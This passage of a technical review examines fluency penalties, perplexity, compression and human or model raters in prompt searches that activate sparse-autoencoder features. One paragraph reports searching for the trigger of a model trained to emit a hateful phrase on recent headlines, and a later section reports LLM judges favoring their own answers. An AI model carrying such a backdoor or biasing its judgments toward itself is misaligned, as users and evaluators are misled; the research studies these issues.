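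A second model can therefore help as part of a ratio, even though it doesn't help as a replacement. Repetition lowers both the numerator and the denominator, so most of its benefit cancels out. This only works if the two models copy about equally well. If A copies much better than B, repeated text is unusually predictable for A and gets a better ratio.

A fluency judge can't use the ratio alone. If two models both assign very low probability to a string of gibberish, its ratio is close to 1, which may be close to the ratio for good text. Memorized passages get the lowest ratios, because Carlini and colleagues designed the method to find them. The zlib ratio, for instance, often picked out news headlines, license files and repeated strings from forums. A search that minimized the ratio might therefore replace repetition with boilerplate, and it would need a separate limit on cross-entropy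 to exclude gibberish.

#### Why compression says little about a short prompt

Compression software such as zlib replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to the earlier copy. It starts with no information about English, so it can only save space on patterns within the text itself. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) gives approximate sizes in bits for a related compressor that works on tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a new token takes log₂ V + 1 bits. A copy of L tokens starting D tokens back takes log₂ L + log₂ D + 1 bits.

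With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each new token takes 16.6 bits. Twelve different tokens take 199 bits, whether they form a sentence or a string of fragments. A four-token phrase repeated to fill the same length takes only 76 bits, because the second and third copies take 5 bits each. At this length, compressed size therefore measures repetition and almost nothing else. It also counts harmless repetition, such as the second "to" in "Use this to program to a specific frequency". Zlib works on bytes and adds six bytes of overhead, so a 50-character sentence without long repeats may not shrink at all.

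Ginart and colleagues note that this kind of compression works well on natural language of at least a few hundred tokens. A test on shorter text is consistent with this. In *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and tried to recover the next 50. Ranking the candidate continuations by perplexity recovered the exact text for 37.0% of passages. Dividing perplexity by the zlib size and multiplying by it both gave 37.1%, though they should have had opposite effects if the zlib size had carried much information. The test could detect a useful change, since rewarding tokens with a probability above 0.9 raised the figure to 40.6%.

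### Penalties on repeated tokens

Text generators often use a more direct method, lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Ginart and colleagues describe two standard versions: a repetition penalty, which lowers the logit by the same amount however often the token has occurred, and a frequency penalty, which grows with the number of occurrences.

The repetition penalty and the frequency penalty can both fail in long texts. The repetition penalty treats a token's second occurrence the same as its hundredth, and a strong one suppresses necessary tokens such as spaces and full stops. With a frequency penalty, Ginart and colleagues saw a model repeat one token until the penalty became too large, then switch to another token and repeat that.

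One method penalizes repeated sequences. At each step, it calculates how many bits every possible next token would add to a compressed version of the recent text, and raises the token's logit in proportion. A token that continues a repeated sequence adds very few bits, so its logit rises least. On two reasoning models that wrote up to 24,000 tokens per answer, this almost eliminated endless loops without lowering test scores. The standard repetition penalty still left loops in up to about 4% of answers.

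A prompt search scores whole prompts, so the penalty has to become part of the objective:

score(t) = f(t) − λ · CE(t) − μ · R(t)

Here R(t) is the share of tokens that occurred earlier in the prompt, and μ sets the penalty's strength. For a four-token phrase said three times, R is 8/12, or 0.67. In the earlier calculation, this repetition lowered the cross-entropy to 1.37 nats below the Pile average, so μ must be at least 2.05 times λ to cancel the advantage. For one token repeated 12 times, μ must be about 3 times λ.

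Penalizing repeated pairs of tokens instead of repeated single tokens would avoid penalizing the normal reuse of function words. For example, "Use this to program to a specific frequency" repeats "to" but no pair. Word counts like these provide no gradient, so the penalty can only affect which candidates the search keeps.

The judge could also correct the cross-entropy itself by assigning each repeated token at least the surprisal it had the first time. A four-token phrase at 6 nats per token would then score 6 nats per token however often it occurred, instead of 2.33 for three copies. This needs no second model or extra forward pass, but it would penalize a name too heavily when a text has good reason to mention it twice.

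#### Features that these penalties hide

A strong repetition penalty could make features that respond to repetition, such as the Gemma latent for repeated tokens, look inactive, or it could send the search toward weaker, misleading triggers. Features for song lyrics, number lists or computer code could have the same problem, since such text is often repetitive. Ginart and colleagues expect a similar weakness in their method when a user asks a model to write the letter "a" 100 times.

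Real prose also repeats words. Yu and colleagues applied the standard repetition penalty while recovering passages from the Pile. A mild penalty made almost no difference, but a stronger one (dividing the logits of repeated tokens by 1.5) lowered the share of recovered passages from 37.0% to 34.7%.

Banning particular words is riskier still. Graham and colleagues found that EPO had inserted the target word in 8 of 20 sampled stories, and they suggest discarding candidates that contain it. That makes sense when the aim is to lead up to a word without using it, but for a latent that responds to "quite", it would remove the correct answer. Allowing the word once would prevent "quite quite quite" and still reveal the trigger.

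The way the search measures activation can also encourage repetition. When Graham and colleagues averaged activation over the whole prompt instead of taking the highest value, GCG produced a group of prompts with high activation and fairly low cross-entropy. The number of latents with a GCG prompt between 3 and 9 nats rose from 80 to 98. GCG has no fluency penalty, so the new target must have made its prompts more predictable. Repetition is a plausible explanation, because repeating an activating token would raise the average activation and lower the cross-entropy.

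### Three prompts under every correction

This example uses invented numbers to show how the corrections treat the same three prompts. The natural prompt is "The train was late, so we walked home along the river". The repetitive prompt is "lamp quietly seven fish" repeated three times, and the gibberish prompt is "tion velvet ); Kro 94 gle == umbrella ity whilst Ω pect". Suppose each prompt has 12 tokens.

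All the scores below are illustrative. The studied model gives the natural prompt an average surprisal of 3.7 nats per token and the gibberish 9.5. In the repetitive prompt, it gives 9 nats to each token of the first copy and 0.5 to each repeated token. A second model gives 4.1 nats per token to the natural prompt, 10 to the gibberish, 9.6 to the first copy and 0.6 to the repeats. Without context, the tokens average 7 nats in the natural prompt and 10.5 in both the gibberish and the repetitive prompt.

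| Score | Better when | Natural | Repetitive | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Lower | 3.70 | 3.33 | 9.50 |
| Range of 3 to 9 nats | Inside | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Penalty above a threshold of 4, λ = 3 | Lower | 0 | 0 | 16.5 |
| SLOR | Higher | 3.30 | 7.17 | 1.00 |
| Cross-entropy under the second model | Lower | 4.10 | 3.60 | 10.00 |
| Ratio of the two cross-entropies | Lower | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
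| Total surprisal in bits / compressed size in bits | Lower | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Cross-entropy and repeated-token penalties, λ = 3, μ = 6 | Lower | 11.1 | 14.0 | 28.5 |
| Cross-entropy with repeats at their first price | Lower | 3.70 | 9.00 | 9.50 |

The natural prompt ranks first on the last four scores, but only narrowly on the ratio of the two models. If the second model copied less well and gave each repeated token 1.5 nats instead of 0.6, the ratio for the repetitive prompt would fall to 0.79, and that prompt would rank above the natural one. The compressed size and the two scores that track repeated tokens don't depend on a second model's ability to copy.

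Memorized text can pass most of these corrections. For example, the scores that track repeated tokens would rank a 12-token line from a software license, with no repeated tokens and a cross-entropy of 1.74 nats, well ahead of the natural prompt. Its ratio to the compressed size would be an excellent 0.15. Only the requirement that cross-entropy fall between 3 and 9 nats would reject it.

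## Do human raters agree with perplexity, and does a fluency penalty help them?

Limits and penalties can stop a search from favoring repetition, but only people can confirm that the remaining prompts read naturally. People can also judge whether a prompt shows what the feature responds to, and they should rate this separately because a prompt can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

For example, Graham and colleagues describe a Gemma latent that responds mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o relied on the latent's misleading published description, so its prompts missed the trigger. A reader would learn little about the latent from them, however natural they sounded. But unnatural text can be informative. Cardoso and colleagues searched for a prompt that activates two latents at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, and found text containing "Stark magnet first unveiled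 as the". Hardly anyone would write this, but a reader who knows that Tony Stark is a Marvel character can spot both triggers.

### Ratings of naturalness

Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 sentences from their story task, 20 from each of four methods: EPO, EPO with GPT-4o rewriting, EPO with infilling, and GPT-4o alone. The ratings spanned the full scale, from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural). The rank correlation between the average rating and negative cross-entropy was 0.94, so sentences with lower cross-entropy nearly always got higher ratings.

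The raters also agreed well with each other. The reliability of their average rating was 0.95, where 1 would mean that another five people would produce identical averages. The standard formula for converting this to the reliability of a single rater gives about 0.79.

Some of these sentences are easy to rank by fluency. For a story about a hike, EPO produced "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear". For a story about a healthcare plan, it produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". A score that separates these two might still fail to separate two similarly garbled sentences.

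#### What pooling the methods does to the correlation

The four methods differ in how fluent their output usually is. In the story task, GPT-4o's sentences had the lowest cross-entropy, followed by EPO with GPT-4o rewriting and then plain EPO. Differences between methods can produce a high correlation even if cross-entropy and people disagree about the sentences from each method. The following numbers are invented:

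| Method | Cross-entropy | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sentence 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o, sentence 2 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| EPO with rewriting, sentence 1 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| EPO with rewriting, sentence 2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| EPO with infilling, sentence 1 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| EPO with infilling, sentence 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| EPO, sentence 1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| EPO, sentence 2 | 9.5 | 1.1 |

Within every method, people preferred the sentence with the higher cross-entropy. Across all eight sentences, though, they tended to give higher ratings to sentences with lower cross-entropy (the rank correlation between rating and negative cross-entropy is 0.90).

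A similar calculation works for 80 sentences. Suppose that people and cross-entropy put the four methods in the same order, with no overlap between methods, and that within each method the two rankings are unrelated. The ranks from 1 to 80 have a variance of 533.25. The average ranks of the four methods (10.5, 30.5, 50.5 and 70.5) account for 500 of that. The expected correlation is

500 / 533.25 = 0.94

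Graham and colleagues reported this same figure, so their result is compatible with no agreement at all within methods, but only if the methods did not overlap in cross-entropy. They almost certainly overlapped somewhat, since the cross-entropy of EPO with GPT-4o rewriting had a standard deviation of 2.23 nats. With overlap, differences between methods explain less of the correlation, and some agreement within methods must account for the rest.

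For a fluency penalty, it matters most that perplexity and human raters agree on outputs of the same method, because the search compares its own candidates, which often differ by a single token. Hu and colleagues found that probability tracks human judgments best in closely matched pairs, which gives some reason to expect agreement here. Separate correlations for the four methods would test this only roughly, because with 20 sentences per method, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily be measured as anything from 0.1 to 0.8.

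#### Which model and which texts

Graham and colleagues don't name the model that computed the cross-entropies for this comparison. EPO normally uses the model under study, so the result probably supports self-perplexity. The comparison used only one set of scores, so it can't show whether a different judge would have agreed with the raters more or less.

The origin of a quarter of the sentences is also unclear. The main text excludes EPO with infilling from the story task because the method needs an activation score for each token, which the task doesn't provide. Yet the appendix on human ratings includes 20 sentences from this method, with no explanation of how they were made.

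The test sentences also belong to a story, while the prompts researchers use to study features usually stand alone and may start or stop partway through a sentence. The story task also rewards a change in the predicted word, so the search gains little by repeating a token many times. The 80 sentences therefore probably included few that were highly predictable but unnatural, the kind on which cross-entropy is most likely to fail. Graham and colleagues still list generic sentences, word repetition and dependence on the scoring model as problems with cross-entropy.

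They also cite earlier work in which most automatic fluency scores correlated poorly with human judgment. In the study of shortened texts that introduced SLOR as a fluency score, for instance, no correlation exceeded 0.46. The story sentences range in quality from nonsense to GPT-4o's prose, which probably explains part of the difference, since texts that differ greatly are easier to rank consistently.

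### When lower perplexity stops helping

*Correspondence Between Perplexity Scores and Human Evaluation of Generated TV-Show Scripts*, a student project at Delft University of Technology, examined text with much lower perplexity. Keukeleire, Viering and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on 216 episodes of the sitcom *Friends* and generated new scenes with different sampling settings. In a survey, 226 people rated eight generated scenes and two real ones for creativity, realism and coherence. The researchers computed the perplexities with the same GPT-2 model.

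| Scenes in the survey | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Generated, low perplexity | 1.6 |
| Generated, chosen by hand for quality | 1.9 and 2.3 |
| Generated, close to real scripts | 5.2 |
| Generated, high perplexity | 7.9 |
| Real scripts, average of the test episodes | 5.4 |

These values follow the paper's formula, which raises 2 to the power of the model's loss. If the loss was in nats, as is usual for GPT-2, the real scripts would have a perplexity of about 11 on the scale used elsewhere in this report. The order of the scenes would stay the same.

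Raters scored the real scenes highest for realism, coherence and creativity. Among the generated scenes, they found those with low perplexity more realistic and coherent, but less creative, than those whose perplexity matched that of the real scripts. Matching the perplexity of real text didn't make generated text realistic. Even the hand-picked scenes, the best generated group, scored 2.14 points below the real ones for realism and 1.52 points below for coherence on a ten-point scale.

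Keukeleire and colleagues suggest this happens because a writer picks an unlikely word for its meaning, while random sampling picks one by chance. Both choices can raise perplexity by the same amount, but only the writer's is likely to make sense. The same problem affects optimized prompts, where an unlikely token may be there only because it activates the feature.

The survey left out the generations with the lowest perplexity because they only repeated one to five words. People would presumably have rated them badly, so the apparent benefit of low perplexity depends partly on this exclusion. The survey also covered only ten scenes from one show, and the 61.5% of participants who had watched it rated the real scenes about a point higher than the others did. The results are better evidence that naturalness has several parts than evidence for any particular perplexity.

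### Does a fluency penalty reveal the feature?

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty raises activation and whether it makes prompts more informative to people. In both tests, they added Gemma 2 2B's own cross-entropy to GCG.

#### The effect on activation

The 50 latents in the activation test came from the last three of the six layers they studied. They measured a latent's difficulty by how far its activation on GCG's prompts stayed below its activation on its strongest dataset passage, averaged over the run. Of the 50 latents, 27 came from the most difficult two fifths. For each latent, GCG optimized six ten-token prompts over 50 iterations.

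Since raising λ through 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 only lowered activation, readability is the main reason left to accept a constant penalty.

#### The effect on human ratings

To test readability, Cardoso and colleagues had three people rate prompts for 60 latents. These were the same 50 plus ten with prompts that activated them more strongly than any dataset passage did. For each latent, the raters saw three prompts in random order, one each from plain GCG, GCG with λ = 1 and ADAPT. They also saw an explanation of the latent and the dataset passages that activated it most, with the activating tokens highlighted.

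Some latents mainly make the model more likely to produce a particular word, which may not appear in the prompt. The raters therefore also saw the three most likely next tokens after each prompt. They used this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt has no recognizable pattern |
| 2 | The general subject is right, but the prompt is otherwise uninterpretable |
| 3 | The pattern makes sense with the explanation, but not from the prompt alone |
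| 4 | The pattern is clear but differs from the dataset passages, for example in language |
| 5 | The pattern is obvious and matches the passages |

None of these ratings requires fluency. A string of fragments containing an obvious trigger could get a 5, and a well-written sentence about something else would get a 1.

For plain GCG, ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645), so activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings. The ten latents added for their high activation may have strengthened this correlation by widening the range of activations. Prompts that produced higher activation than the strongest dataset passage were overwhelmingly interpretable, even though GCG's output is usually gibberish.

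Adding the penalty did not significantly change the ratings. It narrowed their distribution slightly but didn't move it toward higher scores. ADAPT also uses a penalty, and its prompts got significantly better ratings, but this isn't evidence that a penalty helps because ADAPT also searches differently from GCG. Its prompts usually activated the latents more strongly, which could have improved the ratings by itself.

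#### How much the null result means

The penalty at λ = 1 may have been too weak to change many prompts. If gibberish averages 9.5 nats and natural text 3.7, as in the earlier example, the penalty gives natural text an advantage of 5.8 units of activation over gibberish. This is more than half the peak activation of a latent that peaks at 10, but only 3% for one that peaks at 200. Cardoso and colleagues note that later layers usually contain latents with much higher activations, and most of the latents in the rating study came from those layers.

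They don't report the cross-entropy of the prompts the raters saw, so the penalty may not have made those prompts much more fluent. If so, the comparison is weak evidence on whether fluent prompts are more informative. A stronger penalty might have helped the raters, or it might have lowered activation so much that the pattern disappeared.

The raters agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.650, just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff suggested as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Disagreement of this size makes a small benefit from the penalty harder to detect. One rater was also an author of the paper. The random order hid which method had produced each prompt, but this rater might still have recognized the methods' styles.

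The explanations create a larger problem, because a rater who has read that a latent responds to magnets will notice "magnetism" in almost any string. They were written because the dataset passages alone didn't always make the pattern clear. A researcher studying an unknown latent would have to work out which of ten odd tokens matters. Fluency could help the researcher by showing how the words relate to each other, or mislead by making irrelevant words look meaningful.

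Another experiment could test this without explanations. People would see only the optimized prompts for a feature and choose which of two new passages activates it more strongly. The model's activations would determine the correct answers, and guessing would be right half the time. Running the search with several penalty strengths and several fluency judges would show whether the penalty or the judge affects what people learn from the prompts.

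The rating study tested only self-perplexity, and Thompson and colleagues gave no ratings with their remark about larger judges.

### Language models as raters

A study with three raters, 60 latents and three prompts per latent needs 540 human ratings, and each additional judge or penalty strength adds 180. A language model can answer the same questions much faster. Unlike in a perplexity calculation, the model reads instructions and gives a rating or a choice, as in Franca and Tong's comparison of incoherent text generators.

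Researchers already use language models to rate how interpretable features are. *ScopeSAE* (2026) samples 100 features for each SAE method and gives GPT-4o the passages that activate each feature most. GPT-4o describes the feature, classifies what triggers it and assigns a score. *ScopeSAE* also checks these answers against human annotators' answers. The same approach could work for optimized prompts, but GPT-4o may be able to interpret real passages and not gibberish.

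Graham and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to respond with a hateful phrase to news headlines from after mid-2023. They searched for prompts that would trigger this behavior, then had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 10 how closely each one resembled a *New York Times* headline from that period. Prompts found with EPO averaged 1.08 and those found with GCG averaged 0, although GPT-4o was told to be generous.

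For another model, they mixed each optimized prompt with three real triggers and asked GPT-4o to find the one that differed in meaning. It picked the optimized prompt every time. They concluded that either the task was too difficult for the search or the test was too strict. GPT-4o may also have picked out the optimized prompts by their garbled wording, even though they had told it to avoid superficial cues. Anyone who uses a language model to rate interpretability has to check that it isn't rating fluency instead.

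#### Do they favor predictable text?

If language models rate predictable text too highly, replacing perplexity with their ratings could bring back some of the same errors. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether they do, using pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. They asked language models which answer was better, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results to cancel any preference for position. They also measured each answer's perplexity under the model rating it.

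In the main analysis of six models, all but StableLM clearly favored answers with lower perplexity. People did too, but less strongly than four of the models: Koala, a chat-tuned Pythia-12B and two versions of Vicuna. In a further test, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more than people did. Most models' preference was about equally strong whether or not they had written one of the answers.

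GPT-4 showed the strongest preference for its own answers. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues could not measure perplexity under GPT-4, so they couldn't test whether predictability explained this preference.

Newer work suggests that predictability only partly explains these choices. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites another study in which language models gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity. But when a model compared answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between its preference and the difference in log perplexity. That accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. The model also favored English over Chinese answers when the difference in perplexity was the same, so a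 rater can have biases that perplexity doesn't capture.

#### Do they favor their own text?

A model's preference for its own text would matter if the model rated prompts it had helped write. This would happen if GPT-4o rated the output of EPO with GPT-4o rewriting, or if the model under study rated prompts for which it had proposed some of the tokens.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models check whether answers met specific criteria. For each model, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed answers from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means the model favors itself. To separate this bias from the effect of predictability, they calculated the ratio again for answers with similar perplexity. They also asked the models whether they recognized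 their own answers.

| Benchmark | Ratio for the most predictable quarter of answers | Own answer, recognized | Own answer, not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical advice | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Writing code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

Among the most predictable answers, models still favored their own on two of the three benchmarks, though only slightly for medical advice, so perplexity doesn't fully explain the bias. For code, the bias appeared only when the model recognized its own work. The less predictable answers contained few errors, so their results were too uncertain to interpret.

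*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also argues against perplexity as the main cause. Models no longer showed a significant preference for their own choices after the analysis accounted for the quality of those choices and the strictness of each rater. But changing only the label that named the author changed the scores.

Some earlier findings of self-preference may also reflect poor judgment more than favoritism, because a model that can't answer a question may not recognize a wrong answer either. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* corrected for this by comparing each model's ratings of itself with its ratings of another model in similar cases. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, though those examples accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

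These studies reach different conclusions about why models favor their own text, but none refutes the finding that some models favor predictable text more than people do. That finding comes from older models and from quality ratings of whole answers. Predictability could matter more in ratings of short prompts, because a short prompt gives a rater less to judge besides its wording. Alternatively, asking raters explicitly about naturalness could reduce the influence of predictability.

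Changing how answers are rated and which models rate them can limit some of these biases. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when models compared two answers than when they rated answers one at a time. Combining the verdicts of models from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Using a different model from the same family may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models favor other models that behave like them.

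A direct test could start with the 80 story sentences, which already have reliable human ratings. A language model could rate the same sentences, and researchers could subtract each sentence's average human rating from the model's rating. If the differences were larger for sentences with low perplexity under that model, the model would be overrating predictable text. The test would also need new human ratings of repetitive prompts and boilerplate, where perplexity is most likely to mislead.

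## How does the choice of judge change what the search finds?

People can only rate the prompts that a search returns, and a language model has usually already influenced which ones it returns. The model can propose candidates, score them during the search, or filter the results afterwards. One model may handle all three stages, or each stage may use a different model. The stages overlap in EPO, where the fluency penalty also influences which tokens the gradient shortlists.

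### Proposals from the model under study

A search can take a replacement token from the studied model's own predictions. It picks a position in the prompt, runs the model on the words before that position, and samples from the resulting probabilities. After "for", it might sample "the", "a" or "example", all of which fit the preceding word.

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether such tokens also raise activation. They took prompts from earlier GCG runs on 50 latents and tried replacement tokens from the gradient's shortlist and from Gemma 2 2B's predictions. Some of the predicted tokens that raised the activation ranked very low by gradient, so a search relying on the gradient would probably have missed them. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens.

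They also compared GCG with BEAST, which builds a prompt from left to right by appending tokens sampled from the model's predictions. Across 486 latents, GCG reached the higher activation on 56.4% and BEAST on 43.6%. GCG did better in the early layers and BEAST slightly better in the last ones. ADAPT, which uses both kinds of proposal, beat GCG on 70.4% of latents and BEAST on 84.0%. Because BEAST can only add tokens at the end, the source of the tokens may not explain the whole gap between it and GCG. GCG and BEAST often failed on different latents, so a researcher who used only one could wrongly conclude that a latent is hard to activate.

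### Rewriting with GPT-4o or a diffusion model

Another model can propose whole phrases, which helps when a single swap can't improve the prompt. Graham and colleagues' two versions of EPO do this, EPO-Assist through GPT-4o rewriting and EPO-Inpainting through infilling.

At each rewrite, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o must write new texts of similar length in natural, grammatical language. Some must paraphrase the high-ranked prompts, at least one must stay close to the top prompt, and the rest should try different guesses about what triggers the latent. GPT-4o doesn't see a description of the latent, so it has to infer the pattern from the prompts. EPO then continues to edit the new texts one token at a time.

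Every 15 iterations, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation and gives each of the others a 25% chance of staying. LLaDA, a diffusion language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides, fills the gaps. In a 36-token prompt, this keeps 9 tokens for their activation and about 7 at random, so LLaDA writes the other 20, more than half of the prompt, at each refill. EPO may change those tokens again later.

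Among outputs between 3 and 9 nats, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of the 102 Gemma latents (95% interval 50.5% to 69.6%) and a lower one on 37%. EPO-Assist reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 57% (95% interval 47.4% to 66.3%) and a lower one on 38%. Given these intervals, the evidence for an advantage is modest. The gains were largest for latents that respond to many different words. A rewriting model has far fewer options when a latent responds to a single token.

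Rewriting can also change the kind of solution the search finds. In the story task, EPO-Assist put the target word into only 2 of 20 sampled sentences, compared with 8 for plain EPO. GPT-4o was not told which word was the target, so it can't have avoided it on purpose. It may have removed words that didn't fit the sentence.

### A smaller helper and the effect of the filter

Graham and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as rewriting models, and their results show how much the filter matters. The table also lists each version's effect in the story task, measured as the improvement in the logit difference between the desired word and the original one.

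| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-entropy (standard deviation) | 8.46 (2.23) | 5.38 (1.22) |
| Mean effect (standard deviation) | 2.18 (3.01) | 1.71 (2.90) |

GPT-4o had the larger average effect, but when Graham and colleagues counted only outputs between 3 and 9 nats, the version with GPT-4o-mini won 60% of the comparisons. They attribute this to the larger share of the GPT-4o-mini version's outputs that fell within that range.

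A rough calculation shows how much the upper limit matters. If the cross-entropies follow a normal distribution, these shares of each model's outputs would pass:

| Permitted range | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 nats | 25% | 88% |
| 3 to 9 nats | 59% | 97% |
| 3 to 12 nats | 94% | 97% |

If the limit were 12 nats, nearly all outputs from both models would pass the filter, and GPT-4o might well rank higher. The choice of judge has a similar effect. If another judge scored every text 0.5 nats higher, the share of GPT-4o's outputs between 3 and 9 nats would fall from 59% to 50%, while GPT-4o-mini's would hardly change. The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on both the filter and the model that computes its scores.

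Researchers can also filter prompts during the search. When Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that make Pythia-12B predict a chosen word, they rejected any prompt that contained the word itself, because the search otherwise often repeated it. For "dog", the search then found prompts that begin with "canine" and "animaux", the French word for animals. Related words can therefore also lead Pythia to predict "dog", but this doesn't show that they are the strongest trigger.

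### How two judges can suggest different readings

Suppose a latent responds to prohibitions, but the researcher doesn't know this. Judge A was trained mostly on web pages, and judge B mostly on books and newspapers. The search has found the four candidates below. The numbers are invented, and the scores use λ = 1.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy, A | Cross-entropy, B | Score, A | Score, B |
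|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You may not redistribute this file without prior written permission | 7.4 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| My father did not allow us to speak at the dinner table | 7.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Visitors are not allowed to touch the paintings in this room | 6.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| verboten NOT allow )); forbidden prohib Keine entry | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

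Judge A picks the license text, and the researcher may conclude that the latent responds to copyright terms. Judge B picks the sentence about the father, which suggests that the latent responds to rules or strict parents.

The two judges still lead to different results when EPO is run with its eight published values of λ. With judge A, the garbled prompt wins at the two smallest values and the license text wins at the other six. With judge B, each of the four prompts wins at least once, so the researcher would see prohibitions from a license, a family and a museum, and could easily spot what they have in common.

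Changing the penalty weight λ under judge A would not make the search select the father or museum prompt, because the license text produces a higher activation than either and is also more predictable. The judges rank the prompts differently, so changing the penalty's strength can't make them agree.

This doesn't make judge B better in general. If the latent responded only to license terms, judge B's higher cross-entropy for such text could steer the search toward weaker triggers. The researcher can check either reading without a fluency score by measuring the latent's activation on new sentences, such as a license that grants permission and a prohibition unrelated to copyright. If only the prohibition activates the latent, the copyright reading is wrong.

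### What penalties did in earlier prompt searches

Researchers used fluency penalties to find prompts for practical tasks before they applied the penalties to features. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) searched for short prompts that help GPT-2 Large classify text. Their method, FluentPrompt, also used GPT-2 Large to score fluency. The table compares ten-token prompts found with and without the penalty.

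| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Log perplexity without penalty | Log perplexity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 87.6% | 88.9% | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 75.3% | 86.4% | 14.3 | 10.4 |
| Topics of news articles | 74.6% | 76.4% | 15.0 | 10.1 |

The penalty improved accuracy on all three tasks, most clearly for Amazon reviews. But Shi and colleagues report results for the best-performing penalty weight they tried, which favors the penalized prompts. Those prompts were still far from fluent on average, with a log perplexity of 9.9, or a perplexity of about 19,000.

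Some of the five-token prompts had much lower perplexity but were not good prose. One for news topics was "pmwiki.php/main/Superhero", a piece of a web address with a perplexity of 2.4. Its accuracy was 65.0%, while "netflix/genre/netflix", with a perplexity of 281, reached 71.1%.

A penalty had the opposite effect in *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023). Melamed and colleagues looked for prompts that make a model behave as it does after a given original prompt. For each of 100 original prompts, they generated 100 outputs with the chat model Vicuna-7B, then used GCG to search for a new prompt that made those outputs as probable as possible. They measured the match by KL divergence, which is zero when two prompts lead to identical output probabilities.

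Many of the results were garbled but worked well. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of fragments that included "Produ", "cation of stars" and "efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4's readable guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens. However, the search without the penalty found the closer match for 70% of the originals.

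Natural text helped much more as a starting point. GCG found a closer match for 90% of the originals when it started from GPT-4's guess instead of arbitrary tokens. Cardoso and colleagues found a weaker effect with SAE latents, where GCG did better from a prompt written by a language model than from random tokens in 62% of cases. In both studies, a constant fluency penalty made GCG worse at its main objective.

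FluentPrompt's better accuracy shows that a fluency penalty doesn't always hurt performance. Shi and colleagues gave fluency a weight of only 0.003, against 0.997 for the task, and used a different search method. Classification accuracy is also a looser target than one latent's activation, because many unrelated prompts can help with the same task. For features, the evidence favors having a fluent model propose text over adding a strong penalty from the first step, at least when the aim is high activation.

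### Priors in images of features

Interpretability researchers faced a similar choice when they optimized images to activate parts of vision models. Without constraints, the search produces noise that activates a neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) orders the remedies by strength. Weak ones blur the image or penalize differences between neighboring pixels. Stronger ones use a learned prior, a model trained on real images that keeps the results looking like them. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which parts come from the prior and which from the network under study.

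*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) built such a prior from a network that turns a list of numbers into an image. The search changes the numbers instead of the pixels, so it can only find images the generator can produce. The paper argues that if the image for a "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. A prior weakens this argument, since a generator trained on photographs may add grass only because lawn mowers usually stand on it.

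Nguyen and colleagues tested how much their prior, an image generator, contributes to visualizations of neurons. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes of images and 1,000 altered ones. The altered images were cut into quarters and rearranged for one network, had their color channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The team then used the same generator to visualize neurons for both kinds of class. The visualizations for altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colors and blurred details, although the generator had learned from ordinary photographs.

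This is good evidence that a search with a strong prior can still find what a network responds to. But these alterations were large and affected every image in a class, so the test doesn't show whether the prior would add a plausible detail, such as the grass, that has no effect on the neuron.

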